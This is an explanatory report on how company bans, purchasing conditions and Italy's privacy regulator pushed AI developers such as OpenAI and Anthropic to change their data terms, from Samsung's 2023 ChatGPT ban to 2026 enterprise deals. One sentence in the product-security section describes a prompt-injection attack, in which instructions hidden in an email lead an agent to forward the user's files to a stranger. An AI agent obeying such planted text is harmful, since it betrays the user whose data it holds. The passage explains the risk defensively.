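# How company bans and purchasing conditions influence AI developers

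## How a customer's refusal can change an AI product

Many large organisations restrict which artificial intelligence (AI) tools their staff may use. Some ban a tool outright, while others allow it only for certain work or sign a contract only after the developer accepts their terms on data and security. Businesses now provide much of the income of developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A restriction can therefore cost a developer money, and the developer may change its product or contract to win the customer back. Documented cases run from Samsung's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. For AI governance, it is still unclear whether customers push developers to improve safety for everyone or only to protect the customers' own data, and how much this pressure achieves compared with the law.

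### Forms of restriction and the people who decide

A buyer restriction is a ban, limit or condition that an organisation places on the use of an AI tool. With a ban, the organisation tells staff not to use the tool and usually blocks it on company devices, as Samsung did. Limited approval lets only some staff use the tool, or allows it only for some data. A bank, for example, might let programmers use a coding assistant on test code but not on customer records. A procurement condition is a contract term that a supplier must accept before the organisation will buy, such as a promise never to train a model on the buyer's documents. Many large buyers also carry out a security review, a check of the supplier's security and data handling, before they approve a product.

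Developers can learn more from a purchasing condition than from a ban, because the condition specifies in writing what would win the sale and a ban may not.

Much also depends on how the organisation gets the tool. Staff may sign up for a consumer app, or the employer may pay for an enterprise plan, a version sold to organisations with its own data terms and administrator controls. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests directly to a model; a retailer's customer-service bot might work this way. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by acting in other software. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its agent Claude Cowork as "autonomously reading files, navigating applications, and executing multi-step workflows". For a cautious employer, agents increase the risk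 because they may reach whatever an employee can open, whereas a chatbot receives what the employee types into it.

Several people inside an organisation can refuse an AI tool, usually for different reasons. The head of information security can block it, usually for fear of a leak. Lawyers and privacy officers read the data terms, and purchasing staff negotiate the contract. The department that wants the tool argues for it and often pays for it. When a ban covers the whole company, senior executives normally make or confirm the decision. In government, purchasing officials apply rules set by more senior authorities. This division of labour probably makes organisations more cautious than a tool's drawbacks and benefits alone would suggest, since a security chief takes the blame for a leak but gets little credit when colleagues finish reports faster.

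### Confidentiality, product security and wider safety

Confidentiality means keeping the buyer's data out of the developer's training runs and away from other users and outsiders. An engineer who pastes unreleased source code into a chatbot risks exposing it if the developer trains a model on the conversation.

Product security is how well a product resists attackers who try to steal data or misdirect the product. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email, and an agent that opens the email might follow them and forward the user's files to a stranger. Such an attack can work even if the developer has kept every promise about data.

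Wider safety means avoiding harm to people outside the contract, such as patients at a hospital that a criminal attacks with malware written by the model.

Buyers have an interest in confidentiality and product security. They have less interest in wider safety, which can conflict with confidentiality because a developer has to examine what customers type to look for misuse. Anthropic faced this conflict with its Fable models, which it feared people could use for cyberattacks. It decided to retain no enterprise user data but to run automated monitoring on customers' own cloud systems, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* (September 2026).

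### From a blocked tool to a changed contract

Suppose an insurance company blocks a chatbot because the developer may train on what staff type. If staff comply, the developer loses their usage and perhaps a large contract that the insurer would otherwise have signed. Anthropic, for example, earns its revenue from metered usage and subscriptions and sells no advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so it has no other income from such a customer to offset the loss.

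The insurer's purchasing staff then tell the developer's salespeople what went wrong. The developer weighs the cost of a remedy against the sales at stake, including sales to other companies with the same complaint. A new contract term, such as a promise not to train on customer data, is often cheaper than a new feature, which takes engineers time to build. An example of such a feature is a control that lets administrators switch off file uploads. After the developer makes the change, the insurer reviews the product again and may lift the ban.

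This process can fail at any step. Staff may keep using the product through personal accounts, so the developer loses little. The buyer may never tell the developer why it refused. A developer whose sales are growing fast enough may also decide it can do without the customer.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies draft such warnings broadly, so this one is better evidence of Anthropic's fears than of its customers' behavior.

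Anthropic's Fable models come closer to a real example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed data-retention problems with Fable among the reasons Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This sequence is consistent with lost sales leading Anthropic to change its terms, but does not prove it, because Mowshowitz also blamed several unpopular Claude versions and an impressive rival model, and mentioned a possible seasonal dip.

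### Where a buyer's leverage comes from

Developers have most reason to listen to the customers who bring in their revenue, and at the leading companies these are increasingly businesses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November 2026 that business customers brought in more than half of the company's revenue, as 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*. Six days later its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said revenue was split about equally between businesses and consumers. According to Eastmoney's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), Friar added that business revenue had doubled in the third quarter, while total revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion. On those figures, businesses accounted for roughly three-quarters of the quarter's revenue growth.

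Anthropic depends on businesses even more than OpenAI does. In June, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) described Anthropic as 80% enterprise. If that share still held in the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, businesses paid it over $13 billion in those three months, compared with about $5 billion paid to OpenAI.

A customer that spends $100,000 a year has little individual influence over Anthropic. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted 11,900 enterprises that each bring in more than that, up from 950 in September 2025. At the third quarter's pace, a customer at the bottom of that range supplies about one dollar in every 670,000 of revenue. But Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, found that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an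 average of more than $1.6 billion each. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it, which gives them several ways to put pressure on it that an ordinary customer lacks.

A buyer's leverage also depends on how easily it can switch suppliers. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment, Fried noted, so they can cut their spending quickly. Anthropic cannot cut its costs as quickly. Tully put its contracts for computing capacity at $630 billion, of which 70% are non-cancellable. Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 45% in the third quarter while OpenAI's business revenue doubled, which gives some idea of how fast spending can shift. Still, 45% in three months is very fast growth, and a company growing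 at that rate can withstand losing some disputes with customers. A rival supplier also helps the buyer only if it offers better terms, so a threat to leave is not credible when every developer insists on the same clause.

The budget matters less to the buyer. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and Fried reported that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. For companies that large, the tool's price is trivial compared with the possible cost of a leak. A company that refuses the tool mostly gives up the work the tool would have done.

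Small buyers gain leverage when many of them ask for the same thing. An administrator control costs the developer about as much to build for one customer as for thousands, so the developer may add a commonly requested control to its standard enterprise plan, but handle an unusual request through a private contract term or decline it. Buyers don't need to coordinate, because banks, hospitals and law firms all hold confidential data and will each ask whether the developer trains on it. Far fewer buyers have a reason of their own to ask whether a model could help someone attack others.

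### The case for governing AI through markets

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, January 2025) makes the general case for this kind of pressure, arguing that governments and researchers should treat markets as a way of governing AI alongside regulation. It examines four mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence. An insurer can charge a careless firm more or exclude certain losses from its cover. An independent auditor can check what a developer claims about its systems. In procurement, large buyers set standards that suppliers must meet to win contracts. Due diligence here means that investors investigate a company before they put money into it. Each mechanism makes risk expensive for the firm that creates it, which gives the firm a financial reason to reduce the risk without waiting for a regulator.

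Most of the evidence comes from older industries. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, owners installed new roofs to get better rates. The US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, can impose security and performance requirements that foreign suppliers must also meet to win its contracts. Walmart and Apple influence labour conditions and environmental practice along their supply chains. The case for due diligence is weaker. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with improving BP's conduct after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but BP also paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, so it is hard to separate the investors' influence from that of the courts.

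Tomei and colleagues give one direct example from AI sales, which concerns indemnities, promises by a supplier to cover a customer's legal losses. They write that AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. If so, buyers' reluctance changed the contracts, but the only source they cite is Google Cloud's service terms, which offer little evidence of why the company made the promise. They also concede that strict procurement standards can shut out suppliers without the resources to comply.

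To describe how uncertainty puts firms off AI, Tomei and colleagues use a formula for risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, the average of possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The standard deviation, σ(X), measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average. λ measures the firm's aversion to risk, so a higher λ makes a given spread count more against the investment. RAV is what remains, the certain gain the firm would accept in place of the gamble.

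The formula is about investments, but it also fits a purchase. Suppose a firm expects a gain of 10 from an AI tool, with a spread of 6 because a leak of its data could be very costly. With λ = 1, the tool is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the firm refuses it because it has an alternative worth 5. The developer then offers better data terms, which cut the spread to 2. If we assume for simplicity that the expected gain stays at 10, the tool is now worth 8 and the firm buys it. Any spread below 5 would have been enough, so a developer that wants only this sale has no reason to reduce the spread further.

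Now suppose the tool also does harm worth 3 to outsiders. Neither sum changes, because E(X) covers only the firm's own returns unless someone adds the effects on others. A fine, a lawsuit or the loss of customers can make the firm bear the cost of that harm. If it bears the full 3, its expected gain drops to 7.

| Terms offered | Who bears the harm of 3 | E(X) | σ(X) | RAV (λ = 1) | Choice, with an alternative worth 5 |
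|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Outsiders | 10 | 6 | 4 | Refuse |
| Better data terms | Outsiders | 10 | 2 | 8 | Buy |
| Original | The firm | 7 | 6 | 1 | Refuse |
| Better data terms | The firm | 7 | 2 | 5 | Indifferent |

The developer's incentives follow from the same numbers. While outsiders bear the harm, better data terms make the tool worth 4 more to the customer and removing the harm adds nothing, so a developer with one spare team of engineers will assign it to data terms. Once the customer bears the harm, removing it makes the tool worth 3 more to the customer and may decide the sale.

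A buyer's ignorance can also change the outcome. Tomei and colleagues let risk aversion vary with information asymmetry, the gap between what the developer and the buyer know about the system: λ(I) = λ₀·e^(s·I). Here I is the size of the gap, λ₀ is the risk aversion of a fully informed buyer, and s describes how the buyer reacts to not knowing. They plot the curve for s = 0.5 and s = −0.5. Suppose λ₀ = 1 and I = 1. If s = 0.5, ignorance makes the buyer nervous, λ is about 1.65, and the tool on its original terms is worth only 0.1 to them. If s = −0.5, the buyer is caught up in enthusiasm, λ is about 0.61, and they value the same tool at 6.4 and buy it. For this reason, Tomei and colleagues strongly emphasise standardised disclosure by developers. A security review does a similar job for a single buyer.

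Tomei and colleagues expect competition to spread good practice, because a developer that reduces risk wins contracts and its rivals copy it. This is plausible for risks that fall on the customer, but much less so for harm to strangers, which the customer may neither see nor pay for. They acknowledge that the formula can also miss regulatory fines and legal liabilities, and they expressly do not claim that market forces alone can protect society's interests.

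### Timing, content and reach

Judging what a buyer's demand achieved requires examining the timing, content and reach of any change the developer made. The change must at least have come after the demand. Even then, the developer may have been planning it for months, or may have made it to satisfy a regulator who complained the same week, so a statement from the developer about its reasons is stronger evidence than timing alone.

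A change's content refers to the harm it addresses, which may be a leak of the buyer's data, an attack on the product, or injury to people outside the contract. Its reach refers to who benefits. A promise not to train on customers' data may appear in one bank's contract, in every enterprise plan, or in the terms for free accounts as well. A safeguard that stops a model from writing malware, if it works, also protects a hospital that never bought the product.

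## Samsung, the banks and the first business versions of ChatGPT

Samsung Electronics began letting staff in its semiconductor division use ChatGPT on 11 March 2023. By 30 March, Economist Korea had reported at least three cases of staff giving it confidential information, according to a timeline in the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 768*. Samsung had earlier banned the chatbot to avoid such leaks, which happened within 20 days after it lifted the ban, according to Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident*.

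### Three uploads and a temporary ban

CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, described each case. One employee pasted faulty source code into ChatGPT, hoping to fix a program that downloads data from a factory measurement database. Another asked it to optimise code for identifying defective equipment. A third recorded a company meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it and asked for minutes. Samsung then capped each prompt at 1,024 bytes, about a thousand characters of English or a third as many of Korean. That would stop someone from pasting in a long program or a transcript, but not a short confidential passage.

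Economist Korea described the code as "learning data for American companies", according to the machine translation Dissent (2023) posted in *Concerns turned into reality*. Jo (2023) reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* that OpenAI by default stored ChatGPT conversations and used them to train its models, and that it was unclear whether any other user had seen Samsung's material. The documented harm was therefore that Samsung lost control of the information, and anything worse was only a possibility.

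The ban that made headlines came a month later, in a different part of the company. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) reports that Samsung sent a memo on Friday 28 April to its Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones and home appliances. The restriction took effect on Monday 1 May, which may be why some reports date the memo to that day. DX employees could no longer use ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on company computers, tablets and phones. They could still use them on their own devices, but could not enter anything about Samsung or their work. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that anyone who broke the company's security rules risked dismissal.

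Accounts of how the chip division responded to the leaks differ. Jo wrote that Samsung immediately told its staff to stop using generative AI for work, while company officials told Kim that the division had sharply restricted such tools but not banned them entirely.

Samsung gave its reasons in the memo, which Bloomberg obtained and The Japan Times covered. Data sent to these chatbots is stored on outside companies' servers, so Samsung would find it hard to retrieve or delete, and other users could see it. Samsung had also surveyed DX staff in April, and 65% of respondents saw a security risk in such services. The survey measured worry among people who had probably just read about their colleagues' mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how often leaks occurred.

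All of these fears concern confidentiality. The published extracts of Samsung's memo contain no requests to OpenAI. Samsung said it was reviewing its security measures and would restrict the tools until those were ready. It also promised staff in-house software for translation, summaries and programming. OpenAI could guess from press coverage what might win Samsung back, but it had no list of conditions to meet.

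### Warnings, limits and bans at other companies

Other companies acted before Samsung, and some were stricter. Amazon warned employees in January 2023 not to upload confidential information to chatbots, but left the tools available. SK hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival in memory chips, and the steelmaker Posco went further and banned chatbots at work. Kim listed both bans as in force by 2 May.

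The American banks are harder to classify. Gordon (2023) wrote in *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* on 19 May that JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT. Two and a half weeks earlier, Kim had written that they and Citigroup had "either banned or restricted" it. Jo reported that Goldman Sachs kept employees off ChatGPT but let its software developers use other generative AI tools to write and test code.

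The Wall Street Journal had reported by 19 May that Apple was also restricting ChatGPT for some workers and had asked employees not to use GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft-owned programming assistant. Like Samsung, Apple feared that staff would accidentally upload confidential information.

These names are a poor guide to how common bans were, because newspapers are more likely to cover a ban at Apple than one at a regional insurer. Staff at a company that banned ChatGPT could also still be interested in using it. By August 2023, OpenAI had found ChatGPT accounts registered to corporate email addresses at more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies. A single employee's account may have been enough for a company to count, and the employer may not have approved it. For OpenAI, though, the figure meant that people at most of the largest American companies already wanted the tool, and the remaining task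 was to persuade their employers.

### The no-training default

OpenAI made its first large concession on data before any of the Samsung leaks. On 1 March 2023 it began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT through its API. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced that OpenAI would no longer use data submitted through the API to train models or otherwise improve its services unless the organisation opted in, and that it would delete the data after 30 days by default.

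Until then, customers had to opt out to keep their data out of training. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out a note in OpenAI's policy that data from before 1 March "may have been used for improvements" if the customer had not opted out. Under the new default, a company's data stayed out of training even if the company never looked at its settings. This helped small start-ups without a lawyer more than large banks with a privacy office, for which the difference may have been small.

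The default also covered some people who had no contract with OpenAI. Snap, for example, ran its My AI chatbot on the API, so OpenAI's promise applied to what Snapchat users typed into it, but it did not cover what Snap itself did with the messages.

OpenAI's new default did not cover ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's U-Turn* pointed to OpenAI's updated terms, which allowed the company to use content from "Services other than our API". Although OpenAI had adopted the default ten days before Samsung let its engineers use ChatGPT, it did not protect the code they pasted into the chatbot.

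In the same list of changes, OpenAI said that because it had improved its automated monitoring, it had removed its "pre-launch review", which customers had to pass before releasing what they had built. Gizmodo (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the data promise and the end of the review together and called the new terms more "developer-friendly".

A review before release can stop a harmful application before anyone uses it, whereas monitoring can catch misuse only once it has started. But monitoring continues after release, when an application may change, so the switch to monitoring did not necessarily make outsiders less safe. OpenAI gave no figures for comparing the two. The customers who gained more confidentiality also faced a lighter check on what they built, and OpenAI presented both changes as responses to their feedback.

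### Business versions from OpenAI and Microsoft

On 25 April, OpenAI changed the chatbot itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds new data controls to ChatGPT and previews business version* (2023). It let all users, paying or not, turn off chat history, and said it would not train on conversations started with history off. It still kept those conversations for 30 days in case it needed to check for abuse. The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt-out and becomes more business-friendly* noted that they did not appear in the sidebar and that nobody could restore them.

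Employers could not rely on this switch, because each employee had to find it, turn it off and leave it off, which meant losing a useful feature. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised a subscription called ChatGPT Business, for professionals who needed more control over their data and "enterprises seeking to manage their end users". It would follow the API's policy of not training on users' data by default.

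Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, brought a business chatbot to market first. Mehdi and Spataro (2023) introduced a preview of Bing Chat Enterprise on 18 July in *Furthering our AI ambitions*. Microsoft said it would not save the chats, let its staff view them or use them to train models. These promises addressed nearly all of Samsung's fears about Bing, though Mehdi and Spataro did not mention Samsung. Microsoft included the product at no extra cost in several of its business subscriptions and planned to sell it separately for $5 per user per month.

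Microsoft also set a price of $30 per user per month for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's own emails, calendars and documents. This raised another confidentiality problem, since an assistant that can read everything might show a junior employee the chief executive's files. To address this, Microsoft made Copilot follow the permissions that the customer had already set for each person and group. IBM had entered the same market in May with watsonx, a service for building AI applications, and its chief executive promised clients "full control of their data".

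OpenAI released ChatGPT Enterprise on 28 August. In *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), it promised not to train on business data or conversations, and to encrypt them in storage and in transit. It also said it complied with SOC 2, a standard under which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. A buyer's security team can use such an audit in place of some of its own checks.

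The remaining controls were for administrators. A central console let them add and remove members in bulk. With single sign-on, staff logged in through their employer's account system, so the employer could cut off a departing employee's access to ChatGPT along with their other work accounts. Domain verification let a company prove that it owned its email domain, and a dashboard showed how much staff used ChatGPT.

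OpenAI bundled these protections with features unrelated to safety: unlimited use of GPT-4, its best model at the time, at up to twice the speed and with inputs four times as long. Infosecurity Magazine reported that security professionals still had privacy concerns at launch.

Developers have continued to treat businesses and consumers differently. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* still promised that the company would not train by default on data from its business and education plans or the API. Consumers did not get the same default. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) found that OpenAI, like most AI providers, distinguished sharply between the two groups. Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations in August 2025 unless they opted out, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup*. The roundup also cited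 Stanford researchers' finding that nearly all leading developers trained on users' conversations by default.

The no-training default therefore covered many organizations that had not complained, including small companies and universities, but not people using the free product. One likely reason is that an individual who leaves over the terms takes away little or no revenue. Developers can also use conversations as training data, and they would lose those of free users if they extended the default to everyone.

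### Testing the bans against the calendar

The order of events rules out some of the simpler stories about what the bans achieved.

| Date in 2023 | Buyers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| January | Amazon warns its staff | |
| 1 March | | OpenAI stops training on API data by default |
| 11–30 March | Samsung's chip division opens ChatGPT; the press reports three uploads | |
| 25 April | | OpenAI adds the chat-history switch and announces ChatGPT Business |
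| 28 April | Samsung tells DX staff of a ban from 1 May | |
| 19 May | Fortune reports Apple's limits | |
| 18 July | | Microsoft previews Bing Chat Enterprise |
| 28 August | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT Enterprise |

Samsung's memo cannot have caused the API default, which came eight weeks earlier. It also did not prompt the plan for a business version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had announced three days before the memo. Samsung's earlier ban in its chip division, which it lifted on 11 March, may have overlapped with OpenAI's decision, but there is no sign that OpenAI knew of it.

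Altman nevertheless credited customers. On 5 May he told CNBC that they "clearly want us not to train on their data" and that OpenAI had changed its plans as a result. He was describing the change of 1 March, made two months before Samsung's ban took effect on 1 May. A chief executive also has an interest in appearing to listen to customers, so the March announcement is better evidence of their influence. In it, OpenAI said it had spent six months collecting feedback from API customers. OpenAI was therefore gathering complaints about data from around September 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November and any company could ban it.

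Customers therefore probably did bring about the API default, but by complaining about a product they were already paying for rather than by banning it. The customers OpenAI showcased in March were companies such as Snap, Instacart and Shopify, which were building its models into their own products. They could describe exactly what they disliked, and OpenAI's response also included better documentation, simpler terms and an apology for unreliable service. This fits the view that developers learn more from a specific complaint than from a refusal to use their product.

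Developer criticism and customer demand are therefore much the same explanation, and OpenAI's desire for revenue is largely consistent with it. On the day it changed the data terms, OpenAI also passed on the savings from a 90% cut in the cost of running ChatGPT since December and offered large users dedicated computing capacity. It was trying to sell more, and the complaints mattered because they hindered sales.

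A more serious rival explanation is that OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the promise. Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT* reports that Altman told CNBC that OpenAI did not train on API data and "we haven't for a while". He may have meant only the two months since 1 March. If he meant longer, OpenAI had already stopped, perhaps because it did not need the data, and customers won a written commitment to an existing practice. That commitment would still be worth having, because OpenAI could no longer quietly resume training on their data without changing its terms.

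The April announcement had more than one likely cause. The Decoder described it as a response to criticism from companies and government agencies, and Italy had suspended ChatGPT over personal data weeks earlier. A privacy regulator worried about ordinary users would want the switch rather than the subscription, because the switch gives every user some say over their data. The switch does little for employers, but the subscription's central controls meet their needs.

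The case that the bans influenced OpenAI is strongest for ChatGPT Enterprise. By August, companies that OpenAI would have liked as customers had been restricting ChatGPT for several months. OpenAI wrote that business leaders wanted "a simple and safe way of deploying it in their organization", and the product offered the control over data that those companies said they lacked. In another article, The Decoder called the product the intended answer to companies' worries about training.

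The early customers that OpenAI named when it launched ChatGPT Enterprise included Block, Canva, Carlyle, PwC and Zapier, but not Samsung, Apple or the banks known for their restrictions. Competition from Microsoft and the potential revenue would also have given OpenAI reason to build a business version. In May, The Information had reported that Microsoft's planned private version of OpenAI's software might cost up to ten times as much as regular ChatGPT. The bans probably strengthened the case for a product that OpenAI already meant to build, and may have influenced which controls it finished first, but ChatGPT Enterprise would probably exist without them.

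### Promises to cover copyright claims

Some buyers also worried that they could be sued for copyright infringement if they used model output that resembled a protected book, image or piece of code. Terms on data handling could not address that worry. On 7 September 2023, Microsoft promised that if someone sued a business customer for copyright infringement over its use of Microsoft's paid Copilots or their output, it would defend the case and pay any judgment or settlement (Smith and Nowbar, 2023, *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*). In November, Microsoft extended the promise to customers who used OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

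OpenAI announced its own version, Copyright Shield, at a conference on 6 November. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), a website that follows AI copyright disputes, Altman said the company would "step in and defend our customers", including those on ChatGPT Enterprise, and pay the costs they incurred.

Smith and Nowbar wrote that some customers were concerned about infringement claims and that Microsoft's commitment was meant "to address this customer concern". This is much firmer evidence of buyers' influence than the service terms that Tomei and colleagues cited. It is still the seller's own account, though, and Microsoft had an interest in reassuring customers who had not yet raised the subject. Foley (2023), in *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)*, thought the company was trying to preempt obstacles to adoption, and noted that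 businesses could so far buy only some of the Copilots.

The indemnity had conditions that affected people outside the contract. To qualify, a customer had to leave on the product's built-in content filters and other safety systems, avoid trying to generate infringing material, and have the rights to whatever it fed in. A company that switched off the filters would have to pay for its own defence. If the filters work, authors benefit because the model reproduces less of their writing. Microsoft has a financial reason to improve the filters because it agreed to pay the damages. None of this helps an author who objects to a developer training on their work, since the promise covers only claims against customers.

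Of the changes in 2023, this one came closest to improving safety for people other than the buyers. It happened because copyright law let authors sue buyers, which gave buyers a reason to care about harm to authors. Buyers passed the risk of lawsuits back to the developer, which was better placed to reduce it.

### From in-house tools to approval at Samsung

Samsung's 2023 ban, which the company called temporary, lasted a little over three years. During that time it encouraged staff to use Gauss, its own AI platform, according to *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026). An in-house tool meets a buyer's need for confidentiality without any change by an outside developer. It also gives the buyer an alternative if the developer's terms stay poor. But it has to be good enough that staff don't miss the outside tools, and few companies have the engineers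 Samsung has to build one.

In April and May 2026 Samsung tried ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude with 2,500 employees. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House*, the company tested how usable and effective the services were and asked staff which they preferred. On 12 June the DX division, which had received the memo in 2023, opened all three to its employees. Gauss stayed in use because Samsung had connected it to its internal systems.

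Nine days later OpenAI announced one of its largest business contracts. According to *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all DX employees worldwide would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Accounts again conflict about the chip division, where the leaks had occurred. Nam wrote on 11 June that the division had no date for introducing outside services, while TechBriefly (2026) reported that it was already using Claude and made ChatGPT available on 12 June. In either case, OpenAI's announcement covers the division's staff in Korea.

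The dates make it doubtful that Samsung came back to ChatGPT because OpenAI had improved its terms after the ban. ChatGPT Enterprise, with its promise not to train on company data, had been on sale for more than two and a half years when Samsung adopted it. If Samsung had been waiting only for those terms, it could have lifted the ban in 2023.

Samsung explained its decision in terms of competitiveness. Its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, had called for faster adoption of AI across the group, and the head of the DX division, Roh Tae-moon, spoke of changing how the company works and how fast it acts. Samsung also had a growing business relationship with OpenAI, which it supplies with memory chips for data centres. OpenAI stressed that the enterprise version let Samsung's staff work within the company's security policies. Better data terms may well have been necessary for the approval, but the gap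 of nearly three years suggests that the disadvantage of going without the best models mattered more in the end.

Samsung opened the tools before it had finished its precautions. Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday* reported that it planned detailed rules for different roles and a "sophisticated security framework" to manage the risks. SK hynix, which had also banned chatbots in 2023, was turning to outside AI in the same months. Edaily's *챗GPT·제미나이 필요한데…AI비서냐 AI스파이냐는 걱정* (2026) reported that fears of leaks persisted at both chipmakers, which handle technology that South Korea treats as a national asset.

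## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and what laws have required since

On 30 March 2023, while Samsung was still dealing with its engineers' leaks through ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked access for Italian users and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI had to answer a regulator and private buyers in the same few months, which makes it possible to compare what each obtained.

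### The Garante's objections

The investigation was prompted by a bug that, on 20 March, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that those users might also have seen paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. OpenAI said it had contacted everyone who might be affected, including 440 people in Italy.

The Garante's complaint went beyond the kind of leak that Samsung feared. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not override. The Garante's decision *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the four problems that the authority saw in March 2023. OpenAI had not properly told people that it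 was collecting data about them, and it had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people. OpenAI also set a minimum age of 13 but did nothing to check users' ages, so young children could receive unsuitable answers.

The first three problems affected people who had never used ChatGPT. A journalist whose articles OpenAI had collected from the web, for example, had no account to close or contract to renegotiate. The companies that restricted ChatGPT that spring were worried about their own information and had no business reason to complain on the journalist's behalf.

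### Nine conditions for lifting the order

OpenAI's senior managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and the company wrote to it on 6 and 7 April. On 11 April the authority listed nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend its earlier order if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. The table combines two conditions about the privacy notice.

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
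|---|---|---|
| Explain training to users and non-users, and show users the notice before they sign up | 30 April | Published a notice and linked to it from the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Let users and non-users object to training on data about them from other sources | 30 April | Added an online form for people in Europe |
| Correct false information about people, or erase it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by email or form, and continued research on correction |
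| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Relied on legitimate interest |
| Give users an easy way to object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Provided an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Asked new users for a birth date and existing users to confirm their age |
| Introduce real age verification | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September | Hired Yoti, an outside age-checking company |
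| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Bought newspaper space without agreeing the content |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the order and 17 days after the Garante set its conditions.

The order's influence is clearest in the opt-out for people who did not use ChatGPT. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it had added this option only after the Garante intervened. That admission is stronger evidence of influence than timing alone, although OpenAI was facing a fine and had reason to appear cooperative. The opt-out was hard to use. ThePrint reported that OpenAI asked objectors for detailed personal information, including prompts that showed ChatGPT using their data.

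OpenAI introduced the age check only in Italy. Yoti could estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or check an identity document or credit card. In January 2024 the Garante observed that OpenAI had not committed to considering age verification until after the order of 11 April. OpenAI answered in its written defence that the law did not require age verification and that it had complied voluntarily.

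For its information campaign, OpenAI published an interview and advertisements in Italian newspapers on 15 May. Three days later, the Garante objected strongly that it had not approved them, and the disagreement later became one of the grounds for a fine.

### The switch for chat history and training

The Garante wanted OpenAI to give users, by 30 April, an easy way to keep their conversations out of training. On 25 April, OpenAI gave every user a switch that turned off chat history and training together. The obvious explanation is that Italy forced OpenAI to add it, as Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested in TechTarget's *OpenAI takes privacy step by changing ChatGPT data settings*. He pointed out that, if so, Italy's demand had benefited users everywhere.

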